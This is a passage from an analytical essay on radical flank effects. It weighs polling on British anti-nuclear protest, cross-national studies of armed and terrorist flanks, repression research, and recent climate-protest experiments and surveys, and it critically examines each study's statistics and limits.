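| MORI, "American-controlled cruise nuclear missiles" | September: 45% for, 44% against | 31 October to 1 November: 38% for, 50% against |
| NOP | June: 48% for, 38% against | November: 37% for, 47% against |

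The MORI figures come from Ipsos' *Cruise missiles*. Support for the missiles rose between January and October, when newspapers were most hostile to the women, which is consistent with a backlash. But opposition fell by only three points, so most of the rise came from previously undecided people, and the government was also running a publicity campaign for the missiles.

The American invasion of Grenada, a Commonwealth country, on 25 October explains the autumn swing against cruise missiles better than the protests do. Three days after the invasion, MORI found that 73% expected the Americans to fire the missiles even if Britain objected, according to Ipsos' *Grenada, Lebanon and Nuclear Weapons*. *Poll shows British distrust of Reagan*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, gives the NOP results and also links them to Grenada. Women had turned against the missiles by 52% to 29%,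 while men still narrowly supported them.

CND's own Gallup poll of April 1984 found 53% against cruise missiles, compared with 50% a year earlier. A three-point change is within the range of chance, though CND could present it as growing opposition. Distrust of the United States grew more clearly than dislike of the missiles. The share who wanted existing American bases to stay fell from 57% to 49%, and 65% did not trust Washington to consult Britain before firing, according to *Cruise opposition up* (1984), also in the Press.

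By October 1985 the missiles had been in place for two years, and Gallup's poll for Lewis found that 52% did not want them removed and 35% did. Lord Chalfont, who chaired an all-party defence group in Parliament, took this as proof that the public had seen through CND. But Gallup was now asking about removing the missiles whether or not the Soviet Union dismantled its own, which is a different choice from refusing them in the first place.

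### Opinion of the protesters

More people were thinking about defence in the weeks after the encirclement. When Gallup asked which topics politicians should concentrate on at the next election, 30% named defence in December 1982 and 37% in January 1983, according to *Public Opinion Background Note 146* (1983). In MORI's polls, the share who named defence or disarmament as an important issue rose from 28% in January to 39% in February. This fits the idea that militants draw attention to a cause, though the government's publicity campaign would have had the same effect. The attention did not obviously help CND's allies. Gallup found that the Conservatives' lead over Labour as the party best able to handle defence grew from 28 points in December to 32 in January.

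In January 1983, MORI asked whether the Greenham protest had made people "more favourable or less favourable to the campaign to prevent cruise missiles". Of those interviewed, 31% said more favourable, 14% said less and 53% said it had made no difference. Among Labour supporters, 45% said more favourable and 7% said less. Supporters of the governing Conservatives divided evenly, at 20% each.

However, people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and some who had always opposed cruise missiles probably answered "more favourable" to show their support. MORI's question also covered the whole campaign against the missiles, including the camp, so the results don't separate a gain for CND from a gain for the women.

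Three months later, on 8 and 9 April, MORI polled people for the Daily Express about the protesters themselves, and the responses were much more negative. This was a few days after CND's Easter chain. *Public Opinion Background Note 156/157* (1983) reports that 58% of women and 51% of men had an unfavourable view of the protesters, while only 22% of women and 31% of men supported them. Opinion may have soured since January, or people may have disliked the protesters all along and still found the protest thought-provoking.

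Women disliked both the Greenham protesters and cruise missiles more than men did. In Marplan's January poll, 67% of women disapproved of the missiles. If neither opinion changed much before April, at least a quarter of women must have disapproved of both the missiles and the protesters. Disliking the militants had not led those women to support the weapons, but it could still have made them less willing to join CND.

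*Spare Rib* came closest to asking whether the Greenham camp had changed people's opinion of CND, though it did not ask this directly. In spring 1984 its staff interviewed 41 women in a London street market. Half said they would rather join a mixed group like CND, one in ten preferred a women-only protest like Greenham, and almost a third wanted neither. About one in three said Greenham had made them more favourable to disarmament or more attentive to it, close to MORI's 31%. The sample was too small and local to represent the country. The Gallup, MORI and NOP series on nuclear weapons did not ask about the camp's effect on opinions of CND either, so they could not show whether any voters thought better of CND because the campers looked extreme.

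## Statistical comparisons of many campaigns

Polls cover one country at a time and can't show what would have happened in 1961 without the sit-downs. Several researchers have instead compared many organisations or campaigns, some with radicals beside them and some without, hoping that the effects of particular events would average out. Few of their cases resemble the campaigns against nuclear weapons, so the relevance of their results depends a good deal on what each researcher counted as a radical group and as a success.

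### Donations to civil rights organisations

Haines made one of the first attempts to measure a radical flank effect in money. As Morgan describes the study, he arranged seven American civil rights organisations from moderate to radical: the National Urban League, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). He collected figures for what each received from outside donors between 1952 and 1970. If the moderates' outside income rose as radicals became prominent, he counted that as a positive effect, and he would have counted a fall as negative.

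The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's rose dramatically during the 1960s. SNCC's and CORE's income fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radical alternative had led white donors to support groups such as the NAACP, which many whites had once thought radical.

The timing supports him only in part. SNCC did not exist until 1960, so it cannot explain a rise that began in 1957. The years after 1965 are better evidence, because SNCC and CORE took up Black Power and lost income while giving to the moderates stayed high. Some donors may have moved their money between groups, but that alone could not have produced the growth in the movement's total income.

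Morgan's main objection is that 46% of the outside income was estimated or missing, which Haines needed three pages of footnotes to explain. The gaps matter because his argument depends on when income changed. For example, if an estimate for a missing year is based on the years on either side, it will smooth away any sudden jump. Morgan also points out that the income figures omit the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, although Haines thought their growing appeal had made the moderates more acceptable. She suspects that he could not find reliable accounts for them.

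Haines also looked at the Civil Rights Act, the Voting Rights Act and two other major laws that Congress passed in 1964 and 1965, which met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League. He took this as a sign that officials who faced both radical and moderate demands chose the moderate ones. The Black Panthers cannot have contributed, since they formed in October 1966. The Black Muslims and the general sense of racial crisis remain possible causes, along with the peaceful marches.

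Donors also had other reasons to give more. The Rockefeller Archive Center reports that between 1965 and 1970, grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% to 40% of the Ford Foundation's domestic programme spending. The foundation had new leaders in those years, and its staff were pressing it to support racial justice more openly. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*, an essay on the influence of foundations, cites research by Craig Jenkins and Abigail Halcli which found that foundations' giving to social movements had grown steadily since the early 1950s. That growth began before Black Power, so it would have raised the moderates' income anyway.

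Ford's change of direction is a less clear-cut rival explanation. If its new leaders and staff were reacting to riots and militant speeches, the radicals were still partly responsible. Only the foundation's internal papers could show what its officials had in mind.

Money can also change what an organisation works for. *The Price of Civil Rights* traces a substantial shift in the NAACP's agenda earlier in the century to its biggest funder, the American Fund for Public Service. So a moderate group could gain income because of the radicals but lose some control over its programme.

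Of these comparisons, Haines's is the closest to the anti-nuclear campaigns. In the early 1960s, SNCC and CORE were mainly nonviolent, broke segregation laws by sitting where they were not allowed, and worked in a democracy. But Haines's rule works only if nothing else was changing what donors gave. Under his rule, the fall in CND's budget after 1961 would count as a negative effect of the Committee of 100, even if something else had caused it.

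### Nonviolent campaigns with armed groups beside them

Chenoweth and Schock tried to look beyond single movements by using the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) dataset. They asked whether 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 did better or worse when an armed group was fighting in the same country. The campaigns sought to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence, which Chenoweth and Schock call maximalist aims.

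A campaign counted as a success only if it achieved all its stated aims within a year of its peak and the outcome would probably not have happened without it. Partial successes and campaigns still under way in 2006 counted as failures. An armed group inside the movement counted only if it had killed at least one person on the other side.

| Armed group | Campaigns | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
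| None | 58 | 35 | 60% |
| Within the movement | 29 | 12 | 41% |
| Elsewhere in the country | 19 | 10 | 53% |

Taken together, campaigns with an armed group succeeded 46% of the time, about 14 percentage points less often than the others. Chenoweth and Schock found that this difference was not statistically significant. The gap was wider for armed groups within the movement, but it was significant only by a lenient standard, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. They also ran ten regressions, controlling for factors such as democracy, population and the decade. Every estimate of the armed group's effect was negative, but none was significant. They call the results only suggestive because they had so few campaigns.

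A result that is not significant may still hide a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the simple difference runs from about 33 points worse to about 4 points better, which is compatible with serious harm or no effect, but hardly with a large benefit. A researcher would need roughly 370 campaigns to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 14 points, and the dataset already includes every campaign its compilers could find in a century.

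Armed groups were more clearly associated with smaller crowds. After allowing for population, Chenoweth and Schock estimate peak turnout at about 50,000 for campaigns with an armed group beside them and 100,000 for the rest. Their printed coefficient of −1.08 on a natural logarithm scale implies a bigger gap, with crowds about a third as large. The standard error is 0.46, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%.

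Turnout matters because larger campaigns succeeded more often. In their model, multiplying the crowd by about 2.7, a rise of one in its logarithm, went with a nine-point higher chance of success. An armed group that lowers the logarithm by 1.08 would therefore reduce a campaign's chance by about ten points, which is most of the 14-point gap. This is only a rough guide because the two estimates come from different subsets of campaigns. Causation may also run the other way, since people in a movement that cannot draw large crowds have more reason to take up arms.

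To rule out poor turnout as the cause of the fighting, Chenoweth and Schock examined four campaigns in which the fighting began before the nonviolent campaign or at its peak. They found strong negative effects in two campaigns that failed, in Burma in 1988 and in South Africa from 1952 to 1961. They found both positive and negative effects in the campaigns that brought down Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and apartheid in South Africa. They conclude that nonviolent campaigns "often succeed despite" armed groups, "but seldom because of them".

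### Repression and concessions

A later version of the dataset, NAVCO 2.0, records campaigns year by year and includes partial gains. Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, used part of it to study mainly nonviolent movements in which a violent group pursued the same goals. Governments were more likely to repress these movements, and repressed them more harshly. Fewer people turned out after the repression, but the campaigns did not necessarily make less progress overall.

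If armed groups bring repression and smaller crowds, campaigns should make less progress, so something may have made up for the loss, perhaps concessions won by the threat of violence. Dasch and colleagues list Tompkins among the studies that found favourable effects, but Tompkins's "not necessarily detrimental" is a much weaker claim.

Koopmans (1997), in *Dynamics of Repression and Mobilization*, describes a problem common to studies of repression. Protest provokes repression and repression affects protest, so a correlation between them may reflect either effect or both. In a review he cites, 91% of studies compared cases at a single point in time, so they could not trace the order of events. Yearly data are better, but police and protesters react to each other within days.

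Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019), in *Better the Devil You Know?*, thought earlier studies had mixed together kinds of violence that governments see differently. A riot is usually over quickly, but a group that plans bombings may grow into an army, so officials have a reason to make a deal with the moderates before it does. The deal is worth making only if the moderates can keep their supporters from joining the bombers, which is more likely in a movement with a clear central leadership. Belgioioso and colleagues therefore predicted that terrorism would help hierarchical nonviolent campaigns and do nothing for loosely organised ones.

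They tested this on 109 campaigns between 1946 and 2006, with 307 yearly observations. They counted a year as one of terrorism if groups with the same broad aims as the campaign carried out at least three attacks. They counted a campaign as making substantial gains if the government changed policy, removed a leader, opened negotiations or gave in completely. They also checked that the attacks had come before the concessions.

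Neither terrorism nor hierarchy made much difference alone. Campaigns made substantial gains in 46% of the years with terrorism and 36% of the years without it, and in 40% of the years with a hierarchical leadership and 37% of the years without one. But after controls for size, repression and other factors, terrorism had a large positive effect on hierarchical campaigns and almost none on loosely organised ones. Neither riots nor a general measure of violent flanks showed the same pattern.

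The size of the effect is a reason for caution. On the published estimates, if a hierarchical campaign had a one in five chance of substantial gains in a given year, terrorism would raise that chance to about four in five. That figure must be based on few observations. If hierarchy and terrorism were unrelated, about 29 of the yearly observations would have had both, and several would have come from the same campaign.

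Belgioioso and colleagues illustrate their argument with the campaign against the Thai prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra in 2005 and 2006. After attacks on him and on the justice ministry, he called an early election, saying that ill-intentioned people were trying to infiltrate the protests and start violence. He had an obvious motive to present a retreat as a way to prevent bloodshed. In Sri Lanka, by contrast, the moderate Tamil leaders were weak, and the Tamil Tigers displaced them and fought a civil war until 2009.

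The Clamshell Alliance is an interesting comparison, although nobody at Seabrook planned anything like terrorism. It had no strong central leadership, and its Coordinating Committee could not make the fence-cutters keep the bargain it had made with the attorney general. An official who thought as Belgioioso and colleagues suggest would have hesitated to make the Alliance a second offer.

Chenoweth (2023) reviewed the field in *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*. She judged that organised armed violence appears to lower a nonviolent movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed collective violence, such as rioting, are more ambiguous. The result for hierarchical movements is therefore an exception to the general pattern, and it rests on few cases.

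### Where the anti-nuclear campaigns would fall

In their review of the literature, Chenoweth and Schock rank nonviolent direct action as more radical than conventional politics, and violent action as more radical than either. Their statistics test only the effect of violent flanks. NAVCO counts sit-ins, boycotts and civil disobedience as ordinary methods of a nonviolent campaign. If the British movement had been in the dataset, CND and the Committee of 100 would have been one nonviolent campaign with no armed flank. These studies therefore do not compare lawful campaigns with and without nonviolent law-breakers, which is the comparison that matters for the anti-nuclear movement.

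The anti-nuclear movement would not have been in the dataset, because it wanted to change a policy, not remove a government. Chenoweth and Schock's campaigns also faced less democratic governments, which averaged −3.1 on a scale from −10 to 10, while Britain and the United States were at or near the top during both waves of protest. Belgioioso and colleagues warn that maximalist campaigns are so rare in democracies that the few in their data are probably untypical. In a dictatorship, an armed group can make every protest dangerous, but people who joined CND's Easter march in 1962 did not risk being shot because of what had happened in Parliament Square.

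Attendance at that march also held steady, so the relationship between armed groups and turnout seems a poor guide to the effect of sit-downs. The mechanism may still have a weak effect where militants only frighten people. Many people who might have marched to Seabrook did not want to face tear gas.

The more useful statistics come from democracies. Chenoweth and Schock cite William Gamson's study of 53 randomly chosen groups that challenged the authorities in the United States between 1800 and 1945. When several groups pursued the same interests, the presence of a more militant group did not make the less militant ones more likely to succeed. Some of the groups he studied had limited demands, so his finding is more relevant to the Freeze campaign than anything from NAVCO. But 53 groups are too few to rule out a medium-sized effect in either direction.

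Omar Wasow's research on American protests also found that people who lived near violent protests became more likely to vote Republican, while frequent nonviolent protest nearby moved votes to the Democrats. Farrer and Klein, as summarised by Dasch and colleagues, found that the Green Party won fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage. Their case is closer to Plowshares than Wasow's because a lawful party sought votes while others damaged property for a similar cause. However, saboteurs choose where to act, and places with bitter logging or building disputes may already have been turning against the Greens. Plowshares also differed in that its activists struck guarded plants and bases, which gave local voters little reason to feel threatened.

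### Repression of anti-nuclear protesters

Opp and Roehl (1990) studied activists in the West German movement against nuclear power to examine how repression affects protest. In their model, as Koopmans summarises it, repression deters people directly because they may be arrested, injured or fined. It may also strengthen a group's solidarity and its members' belief that they ought to protest, which encourages people to take part.

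The balance can be written as

change in protest = −*d* + *s* × *m*,

where *d* is the direct deterrent effect, *s* is how far repression strengthens solidarity and a sense of duty, and *m* is how much those feelings raise protest. Repression increases protest when *s* × *m* is greater than *d*. With invented values of 0.2 for *d* and 0.5 for *m*, that happens once *s* passes 0.4.

In their account, the size of *s* depends on whether the repression seems legitimate. They call repression of illegal protest legitimate and repression of legal protest illegitimate. As with backfire, protesters who seem to deserve their punishment attract less sympathy.

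Militants can affect moderates indirectly, through how the authorities respond. If the police punish only the people who broke the law, the lawful organisation should gain little sympathy. If officials also stop lawful protest, they may increase turnout at the moderates' marches. The ban on the Trafalgar Square meeting of September 1961 fits the second case, because it enlarged the crowd.

The Wethersfield trial fits the first case less well. The authorities could present the sentences as deserved, yet the Committee's supporters turned out in large numbers over the following month, and turnout fell well short only in June. Solidarity may have raised turnout at first and fear may have reduced it later, a change that a model with a single total effect would miss.

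Koopmans studied the German extreme right from 1991 to 1994, using newspaper reports from all sixteen federal states. He found that more protest followed when police used force at an event, while trials and bans on organisations and demonstrations reduced protest. He suggested that courts and ministries act more consistently than police in the street and have more legitimacy, and that their measures reach the organisation behind the protest. The Committee of 100 broadly fits his results, since it grew after the mass arrests of April 1961 and shrank after the trial of 1962. The September ban is an exception, and three events in one movement could fit many explanations. About three quarters of the German protests he counted were violent, so the public would have judged bans on them quite differently from a ban on Bertrand Russell.

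Later work on peaceful protesters suggests that repression has weaker or more mixed effects. In *The Effect of Repression on Protest*, Pilati (2021) found that repression did not significantly change protesters' tactics during European conflicts over austerity, where violence was almost absent and tactics stayed moderate. In *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*, a study of committed climate activists, repression mostly strengthened the intention to take disruptive action, while fear reduced it by a smaller amount. People who already accept arrest are probably the hardest to deter, and the study measured intentions rather than actions. If the same held for the anti-nuclear campaigns, harsh policing would have kept the militants going, but we still would not know whether it encouraged the people who only marched or kept them at home.

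## Experiments and surveys on present-day protest

Pollsters who asked about disarmament in 1961 and 1983 did not ask whether the militants had changed anyone's opinion of CND. Since 2022 researchers have asked thousands of people that sort of question about present-day groups, nearly all of them climate or animal rights campaigners. Some have run experiments, choosing at random who reads about a radical group and who reads about a more moderate one. Because the two sets of readers differ only by chance beforehand, a large difference in their opinions afterwards probably comes from what they read. Others have surveyed the public before and after a real protest, or followed newspaper coverage over several years.

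### Two experiments with invented groups

Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments on 2,772 people from an online panel of paid survey-takers, with an equal mix of Republicans, Democrats and Independents. Each person read about two groups in the same movement. The description of the first group came in four versions, because the researchers varied its aims and its tactics separately. After answering questions about that group, everyone read the same description of a moderate group.

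| | Animal rights experiment | Climate experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,116 | 1,656 |
| Neighbour's moderate aims | Better conditions on factory farms; less meat-eating | Phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years |
| Neighbour's radical aims | End all human use of animals for food and by-products | End all use of fossil fuels within a year |
| Neighbour's moderate tactics | Peaceful demonstrations, marches, teach-ins | Peaceful marches, mass teach-ins |
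| Neighbour's radical tactics | Blocking traffic and offices; dousing streets and meat lorries with blood and entrails; in some cases advocating violence against farmers | Damaging fossil fuel companies' property; throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars |
| The moderate group | Holds demonstrations with singing, chanting and speeches | Lobbies, petitions, demonstrates peacefully and trains local people |

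The animal rights experiment's radical tactics combined blockades with calls for violence against people. The Committee of 100 and the Greenham women used blockades but did not call for such violence. In the climate experiment, the militants threw stones. Neither experiment can show the effect of a peaceful sit-down by itself.

When the other group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a hundred-point scale in the climate one. Participants also saw the moderate group's tactics as less radical and identified with it more. In the climate experiment they were more willing to attend one of its events or sign its petition. These results fit the contrast effect and go against assimilation. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly, although Republicans supported the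 moderate groups less to begin with.

The radical tactics did not seem to damage the wider cause. In the animal rights experiment, people who had read about them were no less willing to cut down on meat, and in the climate experiment, people who had read about them were no less supportive of climate policies.

The other group's aims mattered much less than its tactics. Radical aims raised identification with the moderate group in the animal rights experiment but had no clear effect on support for it in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what a group has done than to what it says it wants, because groups write their own mission statements.

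The averages for the four versions show something else. The last column gives the moderates' gain in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers are spread.

| Experiment | Neighbour's aims | Support when neighbour was peaceful | Support when neighbour used radical tactics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | Moderate | 4.90 | 5.32 | 0.26 |
| Animal rights | Radical | 5.12 | 5.17 | 0.03 |
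| Climate | Moderate | 68.4 | 73.5 | 0.18 |
| Climate | Radical | 70.2 | 72.8 | 0.09 |

In both experiments the moderates gained more when the militants had moderate aims. The difference could be due to chance, since it narrowly missed statistical significance in the animal rights experiment and fell well short of it in the climate experiment. If the difference is real, CND should have gained more from the Committee of 100 in 1961, when the two made the same demand, than the Freeze campaign did from the Plowshares activists, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

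### The size of the gain

Across all four versions, the moderates gained 0.24 points in the animal rights experiment. Answers had a standard deviation of about 1.70, so the gain was 0.14 standard deviations. The gain in the climate experiment was also 0.14 standard deviations (3.84 / 27.8).

Psychologists would call this a small effect. A randomly chosen person who had read about the radical tactics would support the moderate group more strongly than a randomly chosen person who had read about the peaceful ones about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect size could be between about 0.02 and 0.26 in the animal rights experiment and between 0.04 and 0.23 in the climate one.

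In the animal rights experiment, the militants lost far more support than the moderates gained. Support for the neighbouring group was 3.94 when it was peaceful and 2.99 when it used radical tactics. This drop of 0.95 points is roughly half a standard deviation and four times the moderates' gain, so total support for animal rights groups was higher when both were peaceful. Radical tactics could still be worthwhile if the moderates do the negotiating and fundraising, because their popularity would then matter more.

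In both experiments, participants read about a moderate group alongside either a radical group or another peaceful one. Nobody read about the moderate group alone, so the results do not show whether moderates are better off beside militants than on their own. A second peaceful group may make the moderate one seem less distinctive, for example, and then part of the apparent gain from militants would come from avoiding that disadvantage. If Russell had not founded the Committee of 100, CND would have been the only large organisation in the British movement, a situation these experiments did not include.

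The evidence for how the gain came about is also weaker than the evidence that it happened. The researchers assigned the tactics at random but only measured how far people identified with the moderates, and people may identify with a group because they already support it. The climate experiment also showed a trace of assimilation. Participants who had read about radical tactics assumed that other people supported the moderate group more, and once Simpson and colleagues controlled for this, the remaining effect on support was negative. Contrast outweighed assimilation here, but the two groups appeared one straight after the other, which the researchers acknowledge probably favours contrast.

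### Later experiments

Dasch and colleagues had participants read invented newspaper articles about protest groups. In a British experiment, the articles described two student groups protesting against a university's decision to serve less environmentally friendly food at its events. In an American one, they described two groups in Uintah County that opposed fracking. Some participants read about two peaceful groups, some about two violent ones, and some about one of each. The violence in the British article included a demonstration that injured a security guard and harassment of people who would not sign a petition. In the American article, a demonstration turned into a riot and activists vandalised the mayor's house.

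The two experiments gave different results. In Britain, support for the moderates rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale when the other group was violent. In the United States it rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which could be chance. Instead, the American militants lost support when the other group was peaceful, averaging 1.91 compared with 2.70 when both groups were violent.

The American sample also included enough sceptics to test whether sympathy with the cause made a difference. People with strong environmental views supported the moderates about half a point more alongside a violent group, while support among people with weak environmental views did not change. However, the test of whether the two sets of respondents reacted differently was inconclusive.

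Kane's *Replication of The Radical Flank* (2025), conducted at Stanford, repeated part of the British experiment and found no effect on support for the moderates or identification with them. The participants were Americans, with fewer women and conservatives than in the original sample, and many did not follow the instructions on the comprehension questions.

The table compares the five experiments. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the sample sizes.

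| Experiment | People compared | Moderates' gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 319 | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 305 | 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.38 |
| Kane | 127 | 0.03 | −0.32 to 0.38 |

The results are more consistent than they seem. An experiment needs about 1,600 people, half in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.14. The American fracking experiment had fewer than a fifth as many, and its estimate is almost the same as Simpson and colleagues'. Kane chose his sample size to detect an effect of 0.50, and his result is good evidence against an effect that large among Americans, but very weak evidence for or against one of 0.14. The British result is the exception. The average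 of the five results, weighted by sample size, is about 0.17.

A sixth experiment, much larger than the other five together, counts against even this modest figure. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, describes a survey experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French people. Participants were either in a control group or read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The researchers found no evidence that the extreme actions raised support for a more moderate climate group. If they divided the sample evenly, each of the five groups had about 1,600 people, so a comparison between any two would almost certainly have detected a gain of 0.14.

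The French tactics also match the anti-nuclear campaigns better, since occupying a building and blocking transport are closer than throwing stones to what the Committee of 100 and the Greenham women did. The findings might differ because an occupation is not shocking enough to make moderates look better by comparison, though the French participants who read about damage to infrastructure did not become more favourable to the moderates either. Americans and French people may also react differently, perhaps because the French see more disruptive protest, but no experiment has tested this.

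### Costs to the militants and to the cause

Experimenters agree much more closely about the militants' own reputation. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that extreme actions reduced support for the groups that carried them out, because people identified less with those groups. The dilemma is that disruptive protest gets publicity but loses sympathy, while moderate protest struggles to get noticed. Willer and Feinberg also worked on the 2022 flank experiments, so the best-known evidence that militants help moderates and damage their own support comes partly from the same researchers.

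Researchers disagree about whether militant protest harms the cause as well as the militants. In the French experiment, extreme protest reduced willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and more extreme actions reduced both further. Jarren Nylund and colleagues at the University of Queensland reached nearly the opposite conclusion, according to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). They gave 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults descriptions of either a peaceful rally with placards or a blockade in which activists spray-painted a building. Both samples thought the disruptive activists more immoral and supported them less. But the British participants who read about the blockade were more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act on it, and their support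 for the wider movement did not fall.

Nylund suggested that people clearly distinguish climate activists from the fight against climate change, and that the cause is now so widely accepted that people keep supporting it even if they dislike the protesters. That explanation would not easily apply to unilateral disarmament, which most British people opposed throughout both waves of protest. The Freeze campaign, which had 72% support in one poll, was more like today's climate movement in this respect.

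The activists' choice of target made no difference in Nylund's experiments. Participants judged a blockade of a fossil fuel company's headquarters much as they judged one at a shopping centre. If the same applied to the anti-nuclear campaigns, sitting down outside the Ministry of Defence would not have looked any better to the public than sitting down in an ordinary street. The experimenters had expected the target to matter, and plan to test the question further.

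All these participants only said what they would do. Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, let 1,907 people in Britain earn up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers, then asked whether they would donate some of it to a climate charity. Before deciding, each person read a short news report about either moderate or radical activists, written in a neutral or hostile tone. Donations were slightly lower after hostile reports, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among readers of the neutral reports, an exploratory analysis linked radical tactics to lower donations indirectly, through how acceptable and effective people judged the activists' behaviour to be.

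The charity had no connection with either kind of activist, so this was not a test of whether militants help a moderate group. It does come closer to how most people hear about protest, which is through single stories that don't also describe a moderate group. Reports of the Committee of 100's arrests in September 1961, for example, did not usually include a summary of CND's lawful activities.

### The motorway blockade of November 2022

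Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects, blocked the M25 motorway around London from 7 to 11 November 2022 by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, which researches protest, learned of the plan beforehand and had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people on 4 November. YouGov surveyed them again between 14 and 21 November, and 1,415 replied. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the results in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Brent Simpson had also led the 2022 experiments.

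The survey treated Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, as the moderate group. The table gives the average scores.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 |

The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth's goals rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) presents this increase as evidence of the radical flank effect and converts it into 2.02 million more supporters. The Fund pays for disruptive protest, including some of Just Stop Oil's, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The increase alone is weak evidence because the United Nations climate conference COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November and brought extensive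 news coverage of climate change. Social Change Lab itself thought the conference could explain the overall rise in support for both Friends of the Earth and climate policies.

The study's evidence for a flank effect comes from comparing individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose most between the two surveys also tended to increase their support for and identification with Friends of the Earth. Each additional point of awareness went with a rise of 0.09 points in support and 0.14 in identification, and associations this strong would rarely arise by chance.

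Awareness rose by an average of 0.21 points, so the association accounts for a rise in support of about

0.09 × 0.21 ≈ 0.02 points.

Support actually rose by 0.06. Even if the whole association were causal, the militants would account for about a third of the increase, and the conference or something else for the rest. If the same proportion held for the headline percentages, Just Stop Oil would account for about one of the 3.3 points. Changes in awareness explain about 0.5 per cent of the variation in how people's support changed.

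The association may not be causal, because nobody assigned awareness at random. People who followed the news closely that fortnight heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the conference, and the conference may have made them more favourable to environmental charities. People becoming interested in environmental campaigning for other reasons would also have noticed both groups.

Social Change Lab reasonably replied that if the conference had driven the association, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have become more supportive of climate policies. They did not, and the trend was slightly in the other direction, though it could have been chance. This weakens the conference explanation but not the one based on interest in campaigning groups, since people can come to like a charity without changing their minds about taxes on flights or heating.

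The survey itself may have produced some of the effect. The researchers twice asked the same people about a radical and a moderate group together, which invited them to compare the two. The questions may also have led participants to follow news of Just Stop Oil more closely. After the blockade, 92% said they had heard of the group, which the researchers thought was probably an overestimate.

There were signs of polarisation too. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with lower support for climate policies among people who felt little in common with Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among people who identified with it. This pattern was clear in people's overall awareness but not in the changes over the fortnight. In April 2022, an earlier survey by the same team had found no harm to support for climate policies after Just Stop Oil blockaded oil depots. The team guessed that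 this was because the depot protests involved more people and inconvenienced the public less.

### Three years of Just Stop Oil

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, examined the group's whole history, from its founding in 2022 to its announcement in March 2025 that it would end disruptive protests. They describe survey evidence for the flank effect around real events as very small and say that "the jury is still out" on how the group affected the wider climate movement.

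British newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil far more often than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023 the group overshadowed Extinction Rebellion's lawful march in London, which drew hundreds or thousands of times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest. Similarly, at Easter 1961 a sit-down by a few hundred people displaced CND's march from the next day's papers.

Much less of the attention went to Just Stop Oil's demand. Only about 14% of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences, and in a small survey in July 2023 only 17 of 250 people could accurately say what it wanted. The newspapers wrote more about licences in the months when they wrote more about Just Stop Oil, except in the busiest months, when coverage focused on the protesters themselves. Most articles quoted the activists in April 2022, but by June 2023 the proportion had halved.

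The public disliked Just Stop Oil. Berglund and colleagues found that 16% of people viewed it favourably, with 33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservatives doing so. Concern about climate change stayed high throughout, and 82% still called it an important issue. Opinion turned against a ban on new oil and gas licences in the summer of 2023, mostly among Conservative voters, but this had reversed by early 2025. The researchers attribute the temporary change to the Conservative government's argument that Britain needed its own oil and gas after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Hardly anybody knew that Just Stop Oil wanted a ban, so dislike of the group is unlikely to have changed opinion of the ban.

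Ministers used the militants to discredit their lawful opponents. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Heseltine had tried something similar when he publicised CND's left-wing connections before the 1983 election. Labour won in 2024 anyway and kept its promise to ban new oil and gas licences, though nobody can tell whether it would have taken that position without the protests.

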